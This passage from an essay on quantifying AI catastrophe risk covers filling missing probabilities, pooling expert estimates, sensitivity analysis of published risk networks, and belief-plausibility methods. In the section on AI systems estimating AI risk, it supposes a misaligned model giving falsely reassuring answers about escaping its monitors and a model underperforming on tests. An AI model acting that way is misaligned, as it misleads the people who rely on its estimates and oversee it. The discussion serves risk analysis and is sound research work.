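The questions about overall probabilities could have been used to check whether the model's answers were consistent. In the printed excerpt, humanity permanently loses power with probability 20.8%, and this is an existential catastrophe with probability 95%. That implies a 19.8% probability of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, while his figure for the loss of power, after five premises, is 5.4%. The model probably attached a running product to the wrong node.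 The rain example has a similar mistake, where the overall probabilities for the sprinkler (32%) and the wet grass (45%) appear under each other's names. Software can recalculate these figures from the rows, so the network's total need not be wrong, but nobody seems to have compared the recalculated figures with the model's.

### What a silent 50% does to a rare outcome

For rows that the text leaves open, Meyer uses the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that assume the least beyond what is known. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For a yes/no event with probability p, it is:

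H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 50%, so a yes/no row gets 50% when nothing is known about it. Meyer calls such estimates "conservative". The code that draws the network also shows 0.50 for any node without a probability, so a reader can't tell a missing probability from an author's estimate of 50%.

For a rare outcome, the default can outweigh all the other entries. The table shows the three-node example with one row missing at a time. The correct total is 2%.

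| Missing row | Correct entry | Total with 50% in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system, monitoring fails | 20% | 3.8% |
| Misaligned system, monitoring works | 3% | 8.6% |
| No misaligned system, monitoring fails | 1% | 13.8% |
| No misaligned system, monitoring works | 0.25% | 29.9% |

The default distorts the total most in the safest row, because that row describes the most common situation. Authors are most likely to omit that row, since people writing about AI risk rarely discuss how a catastrophe happens when nothing has gone wrong. The default can also make the total too low. If Carlsmith had omitted his last premise, replacing its 95% with the default 50% would cut his total from 5.1% to 2.7%.

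Maximum entropy works much better when the modeller has more information. One extra question about the overall probability can be enough to keep the errors small. Suppose the expert gives the two rows with a misaligned system (20% and 3%) and an overall probability of 2%. The known rows account for 1.62 points of the total, which leaves 0.38 points for the other 80% of cases. Maximum entropy spreads this evenly, so both missing rows get 0.475%. The correct entries are 1% and 0.25%, and the total stays at 2%.

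*On Filling-in Missing Conditional Probabilities in Causal Networks* finds that earlier work on this method assumed there is always a unique best solution, an assumption that can fail even in simple tree-shaped networks. Whatever rule the modeller uses, the software should mark every default and withhold the total until someone has reviewed the defaults.

### What the thesis tested

Much of the evidence for the system's accuracy would come from planned tests. The table separates what Meyer did from the projections in the thesis.

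| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The system can turn Carlsmith's report into a network | Done, with excerpts in the thesis |
| People extracting the same text agree on the diagram | Two people tried this on another paper about AI risk, with near-perfect agreement on the main nodes and arrows |
| The system's probabilities fall within the range of human readings | Stated without scores |
| The system gets 70–80% of the structure right | The level at which the system would be useful, not a measured result |
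| Misleading or contradictory texts can cause errors | Reasoning about likely weaknesses, without tests |
| Safety certificates could cut Carlsmith's 5% risk to about 1.2% | An illustration with assumed effects |

The two people each took four to six hours, and the system took less than two minutes. Their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for instance on how likely nuclear conflict is when AI has undermined political decision-making. The paper said that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare, and Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could take such wording to mean anything from 40% to 70%. A better model would not resolve this ambiguity if the author never settled on a number.

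Meyer describes the validation as preliminary in the *Conclusion*, and adds in an appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, that reasonable experts can disagree even about an argument's basic structure, so two people's agreement on one paper is weak evidence for other texts. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer defends imperfect extraction on the grounds that the usual alternative is no formal model at all. That is a fair argument for the diagram, which a reader can compare with the text, but a weaker one for the probabilities, because there is no sentence to compare a figure like 60% with. The simplest improvement would be to have the model quote the passage behind each number and leave the row empty when there is none.

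### AI systems estimating the risk from AI

Using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is circular, but how much this matters depends on the question. In the cyberattack study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one of the two sets of test tasks defined the current level of AI capability for that set. Language models also helped rank the tasks in the other set by difficulty, and a specialist checked part of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then estimated how much AI of each level would help attackers. If a model did worse in tests than it could, the level would be too low, and its estimates might be too low as well. But the questions were about criminals and companies, and nine specialists had answered the same questions for one scenario, so their answers can be compared with the model's.

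The problem is more serious in rows about misaligned systems. Suppose a modeller asks a language model how likely such a system is to escape its monitors, and it answers "very unlikely". This is reassuring only if a well-aligned model would be more likely to give that answer than a misaligned one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would give the answer 99% of the time and an aligned one 80%, the chance rises to 24%. Developers also train their models in how to discuss AI risk, so even a well-aligned model's answer may reflect that training.

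Human experts have interests too, since many work for AI developers or for organisations that campaign about the risk. But a modeller can choose experts with different interests, while language models from different developers may all share the flaw in question. For rows about what a misaligned system would do, it seems wise to rely on human answers and use a language model's answers only to prompt discussion.

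Published estimates add another kind of circularity, because language models learn from public writing about AI risk, including Carlsmith's report. A model that gives 5% for an AI catastrophe may be repeating his figure. If so, averaging the two would count his estimate twice. If researchers publish model-filled tables, later models will learn from those too, and the estimates could converge without any new evidence.

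A modeller can limit this by recording whether each row came from an expert, data, a named language model, a formula or a default. Experts who receive a finished table tend to change little of it, so they should give their own numbers before they see the language model's. The modeller can then compare the two sets to choose which rows to discuss, starting with those that differ most.

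## Disagreement, ranges and the rows that matter

A modeller who questions several experts, or some experts and a language model, gets several versions of every table but usually has to report one total. Reasonable ways of combining the versions can give totals that differ severalfold. The gap grows when experts disagree about most of the table, as they do about AI.

### Averaging results or averaging entries

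Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and two experts estimate both (the numbers are invented).

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Expert B | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Average of the column | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Product of the two averaged entries | | | 25% |

Averaging the experts' totals gives 37%, but averaging each entry and then multiplying gives 25%. The 12-point gap is the covariance between their answers to the two steps, which measures how much experts who answer high on one step also answer high on the other. Expert A is 40 points above the average on step 1 and 30 above it on step 2, and expert B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If they had swapped their answers to step 2, the average of their totals would be 13%, while the averaged entries would still give 25%.

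The 50% for step 2 is wrong because that question assumes step 1 has happened, which A expected and B did not. If the two experts start with equal weight, the occurrence of step 1 raises A's weight to 90%, so the combined probability of step 2 is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Multiplying 50% by 74% gives 37% again, so a modeller who wants to publish a single table can enter 74% for step 2.

Averaging entry by entry is reasonable if an expert's error on one step is independent of their error on the next. This could be true of steps as different as writing malware and negotiating a ransom. It is less plausible for a list of premises about AI, where someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect containment to fail.

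### Two kinds of average

The 37% is an ordinary average of probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which for a yes/no event takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. If one expert gives 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and another gives 50% (1 to 1), the linear pool is 26% and the logarithmic pool is 12.5% (1 to 7).

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, meaning that when all the experts interpret new evidence in the same way, updating each expert and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Suppose two equally weighted experts put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and 50%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by seven. The experts move to 12.5% and 87.5%, and their logarithmic pool is 50%. Pooling first gives 12.5%, which also updates to 50%. With the linear pool, updating first gives 50%, but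 pooling first gives 26%, which updates to 71%.

The 71% is the right answer if one of the two experts is correct and nobody knows which, because the evidence then also makes the expert who expected it more likely to be correct. The linear pool therefore suits experts with rival theories, only one of which can be right, while the logarithmic pool suits experts who have weighed the same evidence and reached different compromises. A logarithmic pool also gives 0% if any one expert answers 0%, whatever the others answer.

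### Drawing one expert at a time

Many modellers combine answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of sets of inputs, runs the model on each and collects the results. Touzet and colleagues recommend it for combining several uncertain factors, such as the steps of an AI-driven attack. The simulation has the same problem as the averages. If it picks an expert at random for each entry, it can pair A's 90% with B's 20%. In the two-step example, it produces totals of 72%, 18%, 8% and 2% equally often, with a mean of 25%. The 18% and 8% totals don't match either expert's answers.

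In their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time, with each expert equally likely. This produces a mixture of the experts' distributions, and its mean is the average of their totals, as with the 37%. It also preserves each expert's consistent optimism or pessimism. However, the modellers still draw each factor separately from that expert's ranges, so the method does not capture an expert's belief that if one of their answers is too low, the others probably are too.

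The ranges matter most for quantities that have no upper limit. Experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean, and Murray and colleagues warn against combining those values directly. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they fit a curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the fitted curve runs from 100 to 1,500 attackers and peaks at 200, its mean is 400, twice the best guess. Multiplying three independent quantities like this gives an expected total eight times as large as the best guesses imply. Hanea and colleagues' advice to use only the best guess was about the probabilities of events, and following it here would greatly underestimate the total.

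With the human experts' answers, more than three quarters of the sampled increases in total risk were below the mean, because a few very high draws pulled the mean up. A reader who saw only the median would miss most of the expected damage.

### The 1.6% in "Dissolving AI Risk"

The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by a health economist writing as Froolow, is a well-known attempt to include experts' disagreement in a catastrophe estimate. It was an entry for the same prize as Pilditch's network. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's six premises into a survey, which 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk answered. Fourteen of them called themselves experts to some degree. The questions assumed that someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked about catastrophes from systems that escape human control.

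The respondents' average answers to the premises ranged from 57% to 97%, and the product of these averages was 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, they gave 23.2% on average. Froolow then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking a respondent's answer at random for each premise. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. Froolow emphasized the spread more than the headline figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

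Critics replied that the low figure came from sampling the premises independently. Froolow responded by keeping each person's six answers together and comparing the results.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each premise from a random person | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| All six premises from the same person | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The critics were partly right. Drawing the premises independently nearly halves the simple mean, so people who were pessimistic about one premise must have tended to be pessimistic about others. The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". But most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, since moving from the simple mean to the geometric mean divides the figure by six or more in both rows.

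The right average depends on the question. Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in a galaxy that should contain many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be unsurprising because it has a 50% chance. We want to know how likely it is that the number is zero, which the average doesn't measure.

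In AI risk models, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 20% or 0.2%. The chance of catastrophe is then 10.1%, the simple mean, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that figure. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.2%, which is too low.

A logarithmic pool can be a fair summary of what a group thinks, and in that case 1.6% or 2.3% describes the group's compromise. It doesn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world, though. That claim treats each synthetic forecast as a possible world, but the forecasts are made from survey respondents' opinions, and most of them mix answers from several people.

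### Why more uncertainty can seem to lower the risk

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) reproduces the effect in software called Analytica and explains it. The model can replace each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a distribution over probabilities (second-order uncertainty). As the user widens the six distributions, the median risk falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

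To see why in a smaller case, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the others. In the last column, three safeguards with the same probabilities must all work to prevent a catastrophe.

| Number of 90% values drawn | How often | Risk, if three steps must all happen | Risk, if three safeguards must all work |
|---|---|---|---|
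| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Mean | | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The means equal the results from using 50% for every step or safeguard. But seven draws out of eight are below the mean in the first version and above it in the second. The same ignorance therefore gives a lower typical estimate of risk when the modeller lists what must go wrong than when the modeller lists what must go right. Anyone who reports the median from such a model should say which kind of list it uses.

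The Analytica model also fits distributions to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. Half of the resulting distribution lies below 1%, and about a tenth lies above 17% (15% in another chart), whereas the reviewers' own totals have a median of 9.15%. The curve therefore can't be a good description of these reviewers, though the modellers read it as showing what experts would conclude. The model draws the six premises independently, which probably explains much of the gap.

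The survey and the reviews date from 2022, and AI systems have changed greatly since. Later surveys have mostly asked different questions. In 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute collected separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. Pooling is still a problem because the camps still disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. The linear pool of these figures is 12.6%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.8%.

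### Finding the entries that move the total

Experts cannot examine every row with equal care, so the modeller needs to know which entries matter. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing an input to see how much the result changes. In Pilditch's network, the printed entries give a 1.58% probability of catastrophe by 2070. One of the least supported entries is his 1% placeholder for the probability that people want an AGI they know to be misaligned and uncontrollable. Raising it to 30% lifts the total to 2.07%, while raising the prior for a susceptible system (one with "levers" that could bring about a catastrophe) from 20% to 50% lifts the total to 3.9%.

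The total changes linearly with each entry when the others stay fixed, so two calculations are enough to show the effect of varying an entry. The next table varies the entries one at a time by two of Pilditch's standard deviations in each direction, stopping at 0% and 100%. For the last row, it uses the 0% to 40% range he considers plausible.

| Entry | Printed value | Range tried | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
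|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible system | 20% | 0–48% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Viable design (the same for feasible build) | 65% | 37–93% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Opacity, meaning that people can't see the danger | 50% | 22–78% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Incentive, when the danger is hidden | 80% | 60–100% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Misaligned goals, when people understand the system | 60% | 40–80% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Incentive, when the danger is visible | 1% | 0–11% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
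| Someone builds it without an incentive | 50% | 30–70% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe without an incentive | 10% | 0–40% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The susceptible-system prior stands out because its range is wide relative to its value. In a chain of necessary conditions, going from 20% to 48% multiplies the total by 2.4, while going from 65% to 93% multiplies it by only 1.4. A low entry therefore deserves more attention than a high one with the same uncertainty in percentage points. The same arithmetic supports Murray and colleagues' decision not to ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Raising one such step to 100% multiplies the total by at most 1.18, though raising three could multiply it by 1.63.

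The modeller chooses the ranges in the table, so a simulation that uses them can miss an important entry. Pilditch set the probability that an AGI has enough power in a system without the necessary levers to 0%, with no uncertainty, so his simulation never varies it. Raising that zero to 10% gives a total of 2.2%, which is more than the incentive placeholder adds when it goes from 1% to 30%. A sensitivity analysis should also vary the structural zeros, at least those that depend on how a definition is worded.

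Changing one entry at a time misses combined effects. Raising the susceptible-system prior to 50% and the incentive placeholder to 30% together gives 5.2%, although their separate effects add up to only 4.4%. It also doesn't test the model's arrows. Assuming that misaligned goals and escape from control always occur together, and likewise design and feasibility, took the total to 3.5% without changing any entries, an effect almost as large as the biggest in the table.

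The pattern differs when the total is a sum over several rows instead of a product. In the three-node example, a row's influence equals the probability of its situation. An error of one percentage point in the safest row moves the total by 0.56 points, and the same error in the riskiest row moves it by 0.06. But experts might put the riskiest row anywhere between 5% and 60%, which would move the total from 1.1% to 4.4%. If they agree that the safest row is between 0% and 1%, that range moves the total only from 1.9% to 2.4%. So the riskiest row deserves more time, even though its situation is the rarest.

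### How precise the entries need to be

Rough numbers are good enough for a diagnostic network if it still ranks the right disease first, but a catastrophe model has to estimate a small probability accurately. Rounding Pilditch's entries to the nearest ten per cent changes none of them by more than five points, but the total risk becomes 2.0% if the halfway values are rounded up and 1.2% if they are rounded down. That range is precise enough for someone who wants to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%, but not for someone comparing safeguards that each remove a tenth of it.

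The gap between Claude's estimates and the specialists' suggests that a rough probability may be good enough for the cyberattack models, but a rough count of attackers is not. Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of the total shifts when one factor becomes known. They found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so no single factor stood out as the one to focus on.

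### Where to spend the experts' time

The modeller can start by collecting a quick estimate and a range for every entry, then run the sensitivity analysis and ask the long questions only about the entries that matter. At ten minutes a row, Pilditch's full incentive table would take an expert 2 hours 40 minutes. Only two of its sixteen rows affect the probability of catastrophe, and those would take 20 minutes. The time saved would be better spent on the susceptible-system prior, the zero in the power table, and whether misalignment and escape tend to occur together.

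A decision can narrow the question further. Suppose a funder would change its plans if the total exceeded 3%. With the other entries at their printed values, the total passes 3% when the susceptible-system prior passes 38%. Experts can then discuss whether the prior is above or below 38%, which may be easier than agreeing on a number. No other entry in the table can raise the total above 3% while staying within its range.

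Disagreement also helps show where to spend elicitation time, since an hour on a premise that everyone already puts at 95% would achieve much less than an hour on a disputed one. In Froolow's survey, the self-described experts put the chance that a misaligned AGI would go on to disempower nearly everyone at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. The two averages were within seven points of each other on every other premise. Froolow also found that this premise did the most to separate low-risk from high-risk forecasts and recommended more research on it.

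The modeller should repeat the analysis after each round, because an entry's importance depends on the values of the other entries. If experts lowered the opacity prior from 50% to 10%, the row for visible danger would matter almost twice as much, and the row for hidden danger only a fifth as much.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Some analysts prefer not to report a single total. The simplest alternative is to give each entry a lowest and a highest value and calculate the total at both extremes. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities could be ten points lower or higher, with a ceiling of 100%, the product runs from 1.6% to 12.7%. These limits hold whether or not the errors are correlated, because they cover the case where every answer is wrong in the same direction. With many entries, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful.

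Another option is to give broad bands of risk instead of point probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that does this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method used for nuclear plants, to AI. The framework also records the assumptions behind the bands.

Lohn goes further and argues that probability alone is a poor fit for AI catastrophe, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3. Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, is only 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides. Plausibility, which is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome, is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.

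An expert's view of a catastrophe then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that it will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability from the first two alone:

probability = certainty for / (certainty for + certainty against)

In Lohn's illustration, the sceptics' 0.1% fits the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25% fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups did not supply these triplets themselves. Two groups' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 250 even if both saw equally strong evidence for catastrophe. They would then disagree about the strength of the evidence against it and about how much is unknown, and a modeller could investigate those two questions separately.

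Combining experts' estimates is harder. Lohn uses two rules to combine the estimates of one expert who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
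| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two opening statements lead to a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is far below what either expert said because the rule treats the experts as independent and starts from an even chance, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both had started from 10% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 28%. AI experts have often read the same papers, and for shared evidence Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives 17.4% for these two if their answers are plain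 probabilities.

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give varied and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He also says experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had less practice with them. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

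### Why a decision still needs weights

A range or a triplet does not determine what to do. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. That threshold lies between the belief of 0.05% and the plausibility of 99.85% in the concerned group's triplet. A decision-maker who acts on belief will wait for strong evidence of a danger that may leave no time to react, while one who acts on plausibility will adopt safeguards against almost anything that nobody can rule out.

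Any rule between these extremes needs a weight. A decision-maker who gives plausibility 10% of the weight and belief 90% gets about 10% for the concerned group and 5% for the sceptics, and then treats those numbers as probabilities. Lohn's own formula gives 25% and 0.1% for the same triplets. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50% and 25%. The evidence is the same each time, so whether the sceptics should buy the safeguard depends on the rule for handling ignorance.

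The Analytica modellers reach a similar position when discussing probabilities. They suggest keeping the full spread of opinion while studying the problem and reducing it to its mean when a decision is due. Until then, the spread shows how far new information could move the estimate. Two rows may both have a mean of 10%, one because every expert says 10% and the other because half say 1% and half say 19%. Both contribute equally to the current total, but only the second gives the experts a disagreement to discuss.
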